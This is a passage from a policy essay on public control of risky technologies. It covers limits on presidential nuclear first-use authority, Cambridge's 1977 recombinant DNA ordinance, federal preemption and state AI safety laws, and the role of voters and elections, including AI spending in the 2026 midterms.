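His broader claim is harder to defend. Presidents acted without Congress before the bomb existed. Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court before Congress approved either step. Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain 50 destroyers in 1940 without asking Congress. After 1945, presidents also gained power from a large permanent army, bases abroad and emergency laws that Congress itself passed, and they would probably have had most of these without the bomb. Britain's prime minister also controls nuclear weapons, but Parliament can still restrain him or her on other questions of war. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted against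 air strikes on Syria, and David Cameron gave up the plan.

### Whether first use needs Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Supporters of limiting the president's authority argue that using nuclear weapons first would plainly be an act of war and might bring retaliation on the whole country. The president can still repel an attack. In the *Prize Cases*, which concerned Lincoln's blockade, the Supreme Court held that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress.

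Congress tried to settle the wider question of when presidents may use military force in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over Nixon's veto. The resolution states that presidents may send forces into hostilities only if Congress has declared war or specifically authorized the action by statute, or if an attack on the United States or its forces creates an emergency. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally has to end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it. These deadlines may restrain a long war, but they are almost useless against a nuclear strike, which could be over before the report was due. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright had proposed requiring Congress's approval for the first use of nuclear weapons, but the Senate rejected the idea.

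*Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a legal memorandum for members of Congress, sets out the constitutional arguments for and against limiting this power. Opponents of a limit accept that Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon. But they think choosing which weapons to use during a war is a battlefield decision, like moving a unit from one hill to another, and so belongs to the commander in chief. Supporters reply that Congress can set conditions on the use of nuclear forces because it did not have to create them.

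Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case sorts presidential power into three categories, from strongest to weakest. The Atomic Energy Act arguably puts the president in the strongest, because Congress left the use of the weapons to the president's judgment. A law against unauthorized first use would move the president to the weakest. The Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Views Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* quotes a finding that no court had ever struck down a statute for interfering with the commander in chief's authority. A limit would therefore probably be constitutional in peacetime, but this would be more doubtful if another country had already attacked the United States with conventional weapons. Courts usually avoid such disputes and could not hear one in time.

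A practical objection to requiring a vote in Congress is that it could weaken deterrence. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and some allies without nuclear weapons rely on that threat. If an enemy thought Congress would refuse permission, it might be more willing to invade an ally, and the ally might want its own bomb. That risk is real, but the threat of first use is already doubtful against a nuclear power that could retaliate, so requiring a vote might not weaken it much.

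### The proposals

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced their latest bill in January 2025, according to the Council for Livable World's *Key National Security Legislation 2025-2026*. Other proposals would involve the president's officials instead of Congress.

| Proposal | What a first strike would need | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu's bill | A declaration of war that expressly authorizes it | Delay, and possibly a warning to the enemy |
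| H.R. 3564 | The defense secretary's certification that the order is valid and legal | The president appoints the secretary and can dismiss him or her |
| A proposal by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman | Certification by the defense secretary and the attorney general | The same weakness, with two people to reach |
| H.R. 8902 | Notice to Congress, if Congress has not declared war | Congress might have no time to respond |
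| Rules on human control | A human decision | The president could still decide alone |

Congress has not declared war since World War II, so Markey and Lieu's bill would come close to banning first use. In 2025 Markey also proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would forbid spending money on an unauthorized first strike. Firing an existing missile costs little, but the amendment would make the order illegal. That would help the few officers in a position to refuse, because they can tell whether Congress has declared war much more easily than they can judge whether a strike is proportionate.

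H.R. 3564, sponsored by Representative Scott Peters of California, would require the defense secretary to send the certification to congressional leaders before the strike (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, *HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"*). This would be quicker than a vote, but the secretary would judge whether the strike was lawful, not whether it was wise. Knight-Boyle also objects that the bill would give an unelected official something close to a veto over the commander in chief, which may be unconstitutional. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) admits a tension between speed and restraint and calls the bill a first step.

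Rules on human control have had more success, probably because they don't reduce the president's authority. American policy is that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. A US defense law passed that December states that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decision. A 2023 bill from Markey, Lieu and others would have gone further by denying funding for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A rule about who makes the decision would not prevent AI from putting false information into warning or command systems, which Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, considers the main danger from AI.

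None of the bills to limit first use had become law by early December 2026, and they will lapse in January, like the pending AI bills. Dumbacher notes that few members of Congress had signed on, although 61% of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The next Congress could pass such a bill, but the president could veto it, and few presidents are likely to accept a limit on their own power.

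### Why the bills leave retaliation alone

All of these bills leave the president free to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Congress could not meet in the few minutes before the missiles landed, and presidents have the most constitutional authority when they are defending the country. Deterrence also depends on enemies believing that the United States would strike back.

The exemption for retaliation leaves a serious danger, because a president might retaliate against an attack that was not happening. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the American air defense command and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radar and found no sign of one. A first-use law might not help during a false alarm, because the president would think the other side had already fired.

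H.R. 3564 has an exception that lets the president launch on warning, before any enemy weapon has exploded. Markey's amendment would require the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to confirm first that "there has been a nuclear strike". It is unclear from the amendment's text whether missiles still in flight count as a strike. If they do not, the amendment would rule out launching on warning.

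Another approach is to give the president more time by taking land-based missiles off high alert, as the review of Scarry's book suggested. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the arms control analyst Tom Collina support this and would also end the option to launch on warning. Weaver objects that the guidance systems of the current missiles often fail to restart once turned off. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first might be tempted to attack. A new missile could fix the guidance problem, but the risk of a race would be harder to remove.

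Dumbacher describes a compromise in which the president would decide during the attack but order the military to wait until a set time to carry out the decision. The delay would give officials a chance to discover a false alarm. It would help Congress less, because a real attack on Washington could kill most of its members.

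## States and cities

States and cities can often decide whether a reactor or a gene laboratory opens within their borders, but state governors have no part in an order to launch nuclear weapons. In a federal system, the national government shares power with lower governments that have their own elections and laws. The US Constitution gives Congress specific powers and leaves the states general authority over health and safety. Cities get their powers from their state.

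A state can act on a technology while Congress does nothing. States can try different rules and copy whichever works best. State and local rules can also force a national decision, because an organization that opposed any regulation may prefer one federal law to many local ones. Harvard's lobbying over recombinant DNA in 1977 is an example.

In a 1932 case about licenses to sell ice, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". A virus or an AI model can cross state borders, so one state's policy on either can put the rest of the country at risk.

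### Preemption

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state rules on most subjects. The Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) describes the forms that preemption can take:

- **Express preemption.** A federal statute states that the states may not regulate a subject.
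- **Field preemption.** Federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that courts infer that Congress left no room for state rules, even harmless ones.
- **Conflict preemption.** Nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

Where states have traditionally governed a subject, courts assume that Congress did not mean to override state law unless it made that purpose clear. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, called a floor, or a ceiling that stops them from being stricter. If Congress bars state rules on a technology without adopting any of its own, the technology can go ahead in every state.

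### The Cambridge hearings

In February 1976 Harvard ran a short classified notice in a Cambridge, Massachusetts, newspaper to announce plans to "renovate" part of its biology building. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). The university wanted a laboratory at P3, the second-highest of the four federal containment levels. Some of its own biologists objected and invited a city councillor to hear the debate. In June a local weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

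The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called a public hearing for June 23, which turned out to be the day NIH released its guidelines. He told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. He also asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any city. Councillors wanted to know whether the risk was zero. The scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received, according to Cambridge Day.

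On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides and that experiments at lower containment levels could continue, although many scientists thought them just as dangerous. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days.

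### The citizens' review board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter announcing its members (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted he could find experts who had not already made up their minds.

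He chose residents instead, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and an infectious disease doctor. None of them did biological research. The board could hire consultants, request laboratory designs, and ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees.

The board met twice a week for about four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. Members listened to both sides like a jury and put the burden on the universities to prove "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city.

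In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead with extra safeguards. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work.

The board's work supports Dahl's view that ordinary citizens can judge a technical question if they have enough time and access to experts. But its members spent about 100 hours on one laboratory technique, which few voters or legislators could do. They also took most of their safeguards from studies by experts. The board's main contribution was independence. Its members had no grants or careers at stake, so they could choose among the experts' proposals without worrying about how a delay would harm Harvard.

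The board's task was also narrow, and it considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its assignment. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told the Crimson that the debate had been almost entirely about accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse.

### What the ordinance added

On February 7, 1977, the council turned the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to all such experiments in the city, including privately funded ones that the federal rules did not reach. It also went further than the guidelines:

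- A new city committee would review every research proposal, inspect laboratories and receive reports of violations.
- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a community member with no connection to the institution, whom the city's health board would approve.
- All P3 experiments had to use a specially weakened strain of bacteria.
- Institutions had to train all laboratory workers, try to detect whether the bacteria survived in their bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
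- The city banned the most dangerous category of experiments outright.
- Violators would pay $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The fine was trivial for Harvard, but the city could also close a laboratory. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the ordinance forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, did some of his gene cloning at a British government laboratory instead. The city could therefore protect its residents from an accident, but it could not stop scientists from doing the research elsewhere.

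Enforcement soon lapsed. By 1979 the city committee had too few members to function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. The repeal came to light in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in Cambridge. Biogen helped the city restore the rules. A Biogen executive considered them stricter than those elsewhere, but thought "the battle" was over in Cambridge and still to come in neighboring cities. He seems to have been right. The Genetics Institute, another new company, tried to move into Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when the city would not issue a permit and considered banning the research.

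Feldman and Lowe argue in *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) that the ordinance unexpectedly created good conditions for business and helped keep the industry in Cambridge. The presence of Harvard and MIT probably mattered more, since Biogen's advisers insisted on being near them. Still, the rules did not drive the industry away, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city.

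Cambridge later used the same public health powers to prohibit a local company from testing nerve agents for the Defense Department. The company sued, but in 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban and found that federal law did not preempt it.

### California's moratorium on reactors

States have much less freedom with nuclear power. In 1976 California passed a law that halted approval of new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Two electric utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow states to pass such a law.

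The Supreme Court explained in *Pacific Gas & Electric* that Congress had divided authority over nuclear power between the federal government and the states. The federal government controlled all radiation safety regulation except for a few powers it had expressly given the states. The states kept their traditional authority over electric utilities, including the need for new plants, their type and location, and the rates customers paid. A state moratorium based on safety would therefore be invalid. Minnesota had already tried and failed to regulate radioactive discharges from its plants.

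California argued that its moratorium was about money. Without a place for the waste, storage pools might fill up and reactors might have to close, leaving customers to pay for idle plants. The court accepted this explanation and unanimously upheld the law in 1983.

The utilities had reason to doubt California's stated motive for the moratorium, which legislators passed as an alternative to a ballot measure that explicitly mentioned harm to the state's people and land. The court declined to look for the real motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and because California could have stopped new plants anyway by finding each one uneconomical. In *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, Tarlock agreed with the result but criticized the court for giving so little useful guidance on preemption.

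Under this division, a state that thinks a reactor is dangerous can refuse it by citing a reason other than safety, but cannot require a safer valve that would remove the danger. In 1984 the court ruled that state juries could still award punitive damages for plutonium contamination.

Even so, each reactor needs approval from both levels of government, so a state can block it. States could have a similar power over AI even if Congress took away their power to regulate AI safety. They could refuse electricity or land for a data center on economic grounds, unless Congress preempted that authority too.

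### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new model. The laws differ mostly in enforcement.

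| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| How soon must a developer report a serious safety incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report? | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

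SB 53 also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. These protections could matter a great deal, because outsiders rarely hear about failures inside a laboratory.

Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. New York's legislature first voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version replaced most of that bill with language based on California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law that also requires an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the Illinois bill had almost unanimous support from both parties.

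### Attempts to stop state AI laws

In 2025, House Republicans put a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed. But members of both parties objected to the moratorium, including Republican governors, and attempts to add one to later bills failed.

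President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025 that called for a Justice Department AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order depends on lawsuits and money because an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorized can displace state law.

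On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace conflicting state laws. It also asked for legislation on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the plan "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

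The first important lawsuit was about discrimination rather than catastrophe. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made companies assess whether AI systems discriminated in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to take race and sex into account. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one that mainly requires companies to notify people and explain adverse decisions.

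The lawsuit may not have caused the retreat, since Colorado had already delayed the act under pressure from industry. But the episode suggests that a federal challenge can weaken a state law without winning in court.

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Two days before the proposal, *Trump v. Slaughter* had confirmed that the president can dismiss the commissioners, so the statement is weak evidence that the commissioners reached this view independently.

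States have continued to legislate. ABC News reported in June that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

### Whether the country needs one rule

Supporters of uniform rules reasonably argue that differing state laws raise costs. A small business that uses AI to screen job applicants in 20 states could face 20 definitions of a high-risk system. The argument is weaker for frontier developers, because the state safety laws cover only a few companies, all of which can afford another report. Those laws are also mostly similar so far, although Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives avoiding a "patchwork" as an aim of the FRONTIER Act.

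The effects of one state's laws on other states are a better argument for federal law. A strict state can delay a useful product for people elsewhere who had no vote on its rules, and a lenient one can expose the whole country to a dangerous product. The danger from lenient states justifies a federal minimum standard, but it doesn't justify stopping states from setting stricter ones.

National security is the strongest argument for federal control. Trump has said that conflicting state rules are too risky during a race with China. State officials also lack access to the intelligence needed to judge foreign threats, and incident reports are easier to steal if they pass through many state offices. Congress had similar reasons to keep nuclear safety under federal control, but it also gave a federal commission the power to refuse a license. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the states' power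 without giving anyone else an equivalent power.

A single federal regulator can also fail. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld its 1965 estimate of deaths from a reactor accident, and states could not have set their own safety standards even if they had suspected the problem.

The case for state action rests mostly on federal inaction. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The argument that states can experiment with different laws is only partly convincing. States can learn whether audits find problems and what they cost, but they can't compare how well their laws prevent catastrophes. Catastrophes are too rare, and one that started in any state could harm them all.

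A federal floor would meet some of the concerns on both sides. The FRONTIER Act's July text would block new state rules on the subjects it covers, even stricter ones. Representative Trahan's November 19 summary instead calls for "floor preemption", which would allow more protective state laws. Companies would get a common minimum but might still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. That would be hard if a state required faster incident reports but no audits, while federal law required audits but allowed slower reports.

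### Can California set the rule for everyone?

California's AI safety law, SB 53, already affects the rest of the country to some extent. Developers usually offer the same model nationwide, and anyone can read the safety frameworks they publish for California. The state is also too large a market for most companies to abandon. The law has influenced federal proposals too. The draft Great American AI Act used SB 53's revenue threshold and 15-day deadline, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

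The Constitution allows states a good deal of influence beyond their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states. But Congress can take this influence away. For decades it let California set stricter car emission standards than the federal government and let other states adopt them. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked California's permission to phase out sales of new gasoline cars.

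California's politics also limit how strict its rules are. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the state has a lot to lose if they move. Only Californians could vote for or against Newsom, although his veto affected people across the country.

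California has less influence over a model that a company never sells. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If the state went further and banned a dangerous kind of research, a company could move that work to Texas and keep selling its other products in California.

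## Elections and public pressure

Madison considered elections the primary control on government. A company can move its research from California to Texas, but legislators in both states and members of Congress all have to win elections. To control a technology through elections, voters have to learn that it is doing harm, work out which officials are responsible, and vote accordingly.

Voters often learn about government decisions too late to influence them. While Eisenhower's advance permission for military commanders to use nuclear weapons was secret, Americans could not object to it. Even without secrecy, voters have trouble judging how well officials prevent rare disasters. If a good regulator prevents a reactor accident, voters see an ordinary day, as they would on most days under a careless regulator.

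Checks and balances make elections work less well when voters can't tell which of the many bodies sharing power is responsible for a failure. Suppose a laboratory leak starts an epidemic in 2035. One president may have delayed a safety rule, a Senate committee may have ignored a bill, and an inspector may have missed a broken filter. Many of these people will have retired by then. Hamilton complained that the members of a council can blame each other, and branches of government can do the same.

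Even voters who know whom to blame for a policy have only one vote for each office, and they must also weigh taxes, wages and every other issue when they cast it. They can vote against the policy only if a candidate opposes it. British voters had no such choice about the Chevaline warheads, which Conservative and Labour governments both paid for in secret.

Politicians sometimes act before any harm occurs. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators consider how an inattentive public would react if a decision went wrong and an opponent brought it up. A senator may support reactor inspections because he fears having to explain a meltdown. But this fear is weak when the harm is likely to come decades later.

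### Disaster relief and preparedness

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for the damage in each county, lasting differences between counties and national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but gained nothing measurable from spending on preparedness.

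Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Yet the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparedness. The $15 figure may be too high. The National Institute of Building Sciences, using different methods, later put the savings from federal mitigation grants at about $6 per dollar. By either estimate, the government could have saved money by preparing more.

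Later research gives voters somewhat more credit:

- John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid and rewarded the governors who had asked. Voters can apparently assign responsibility when each official's part is visible.
- Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) studied the 2002 Elbe flood in Germany. Relief raised the governing party's vote in the flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and about a quarter of that gain survived until the next election.
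- Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2012) found in survey experiments that people discounted distant benefits largely because they doubted the government would deliver them, and not simply out of impatience.
- Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) showed with a mathematical model that even rational voters may refuse to reward prevention, because they cannot tell necessary spending from waste.

The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that voters can punish a government for a catastrophe. One study estimated that President Trump would probably have won the 2020 election if the country had had 5% fewer cases. But more than 200,000 Americans had died by the time of the election, and in 2022 Congress did not approve President Biden's request for more than $80 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics.

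Floods are frequent and familiar to people who live near rivers. If voters don't reward protection against floods, they are even less likely to reward protection against an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. However, Healy and Malhotra studied local spending that most voters had probably never heard of, so their result applies best to work that gets little public attention, such as paying inspectors. It is weaker evidence about a public fight over banning something, particularly something that frightens people.

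### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Open-air nuclear tests frightened people because the fallout reached their homes. In March 1954, the Castle Bravo test spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands in the Pacific and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Fallout also contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium. It passes from grass to cows to milk, and then into children's bones. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth, and their first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had risen during the 1950s. That November, tens of thousands of women demonstrated against testing in about 60 American cities.

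Public fear alone did not produce a treaty. Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost badly to Eisenhower. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 but started again in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both countries' leaders another reason to reach an agreement. They could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without inspectors.

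Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Early letters to Congress were heavily against it, and a citizens' committee campaigned for it with his encouragement. By September 1963, polls found about 80% of Americans in favor, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons. Kennedy had promised the military a vigorous program of underground tests, and about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The protest movement shrank once milk was safer. Voters had helped to reduce a harm that reached their families and could be measured in children's teeth, but there was still a danger of nuclear war, which could not be measured that way.

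### Sweden's bomb

Sweden gave up its pursuit of nuclear weapons. Its defense research institute began studying them in 1945, and in 1954 the country's supreme commander publicly called for a Swedish bomb. Sweden was neutral, bordered no nuclear power, and had its own uranium and capable engineers.

The bomb divided the governing Social Democrats. Prime Minister Tage Erlander initially leaned toward building it, while his foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed it. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, declared its opposition in 1956 and kept campaigning. Erlander could not easily ignore the federation, because its members helped win elections for a party that held power by narrow margins.

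In 1958 the research institute requested money to study protection against nuclear weapons and to design one, but parliament funded only the protection research. The next year a party working group, with the future prime minister Olof Palme as its secretary, recommended postponing the decision on a bomb while preserving Sweden's "freedom of action". This compromise kept the party together. It also favored the bomb's opponents, because building one required a parliamentary decision and public money, so Sweden would remain without a bomb as long as politicians delayed.

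Support for a Swedish nuclear bomb fell in opinion polls from about 40% in 1957 to about 20% in 1961. Military leaders also began to worry that the bomb would use up money for aircraft. In 1968 parliament accepted a defense policy without nuclear weapons, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Historians disagree about how much domestic politics contributed to this. Sweden's leaders also expected that the United States would probably help them in a war, and Washington discouraged a Swedish bomb. The women's federation probably mattered most in the late 1950s, when it helped prevent an early decision to build one. Parliament's control was also looser than it appeared. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that the institute had continued weapons work under the name of protection research. A government inquiry largely rejected the charge that the institute had disobeyed parliament,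 but research on protection against nuclear weapons overlaps with research on how to build them.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

American AI companies do not need a vote in Congress to train a model, so delay in Congress lets them proceed. Voters who want to restrain these companies have to elect people who will pass a new law.

In the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, candidates from both parties campaigned on AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) called it a "newly prominent" issue. Candidates talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. Extinction came up much less, although in one Montana advertisement the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned about it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026).

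Much of the AI money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger rules or attacked the industry's influence spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Donations were larger, with Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reporting more than $180 million from AI developers and investors, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors.

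| Groups | Main sources of money | What they wanted | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
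| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

The industry's apparent defeat may partly reflect a Democratic wave, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nearly all the defeated targets were Republicans. The split in Public First's record suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than AI money. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. Gage counts three competitive races that Leading the Future lost, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the South Carolina Senate race. Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million on that race.

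A Democratic primary in New York avoids this problem because all the candidates belonged to one party. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side gained much from its spending.

The two largest networks drew heavily on people who build or invest in AI, so voters heard about AI regulation partly through a dispute within the industry.

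#### Whether AI decided votes

Polls seem to disagree about how much AI matters to voters. Hashim and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. A Republican pollster found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

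The figures differ mostly because people were asked different questions. The low figures come from asking people for their main reason, and the high one from asking whether a particular subject mattered. Someone who voted mainly because of prices could also be angry about a data center that might raise their electricity bill.

Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Four survey researchers disagree. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), they suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. In their August survey, 65% of Americans opposed a data center in their community, including 52% of Republicans.

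Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) supports their view by noting that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans it counted had pro-AI records. But Republicans in general were friendlier to data centers, and the whole party had a bad year. Other evidence favors Hashim. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a local data center and still voted Republican. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising also tended to do worse than those who didn't, although Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) suggests that this was because Republicans had turned against data centers too. AI probably changed the outcome of few congressional races.

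The local ballot measures are clearer evidence of voters' views, because people voted on data centers separately from other issues. Opponents of development won 40 of 41. Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

These voters mainly objected to having a data center nearby. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned their quality of life. Congress could respond to such complaints by protecting electricity customers without restricting the most dangerous models, much as the 1963 treaty ended most fallout but allowed underground testing to continue. Restrictions on data centers could still slow AI development as a side effect. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

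An issue can influence legislators without deciding an election. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and thinks a strong safety law is now much more likely. That is a reasonable prediction, but President Trump could still veto such a law.

### People who cannot vote

Some of the people most affected by a technology have no vote on it. The United States governed the Marshall Islands when it tested hydrogen bombs there, but the islanders could not vote in American elections. After the Castle Bravo test, they petitioned the United Nations to stop the testing, but it continued until 1958. People in other countries today likewise have no vote on what American AI companies build. They can press their own governments to negotiate or, as in the European Union, to regulate what these companies sell to them.

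Future generations cannot pressure the governments whose decisions will affect them. They may inherit nuclear waste or a permanently altered society, and by the time they can vote, those decisions may be impossible to reverse. A Japanese experiment published by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in 2017 tested whether a representative could help. Groups of players chose how much money to take and how much to leave for later groups. When one player was assigned to represent the later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% without a representative. The stakes were small, and the experiment did not include lobbying by companies.

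Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary legislators. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on long-term issues and the committee responds. The committee also studies new technologies, but it seldom handles bills and cannot block them. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio concluded in 2020 that it encouraged longer-term thinking across party lines but had limited influence on policy. It may have survived partly because it is too weak to threaten anyone's plans.

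A 2015 law gave Wales an independent commissioner for future generations. Public bodies can reject the commissioner's recommendations but must explain why. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway project costing more than £1 billion, and the government canceled it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so Howe's opposition may have helped without being decisive.

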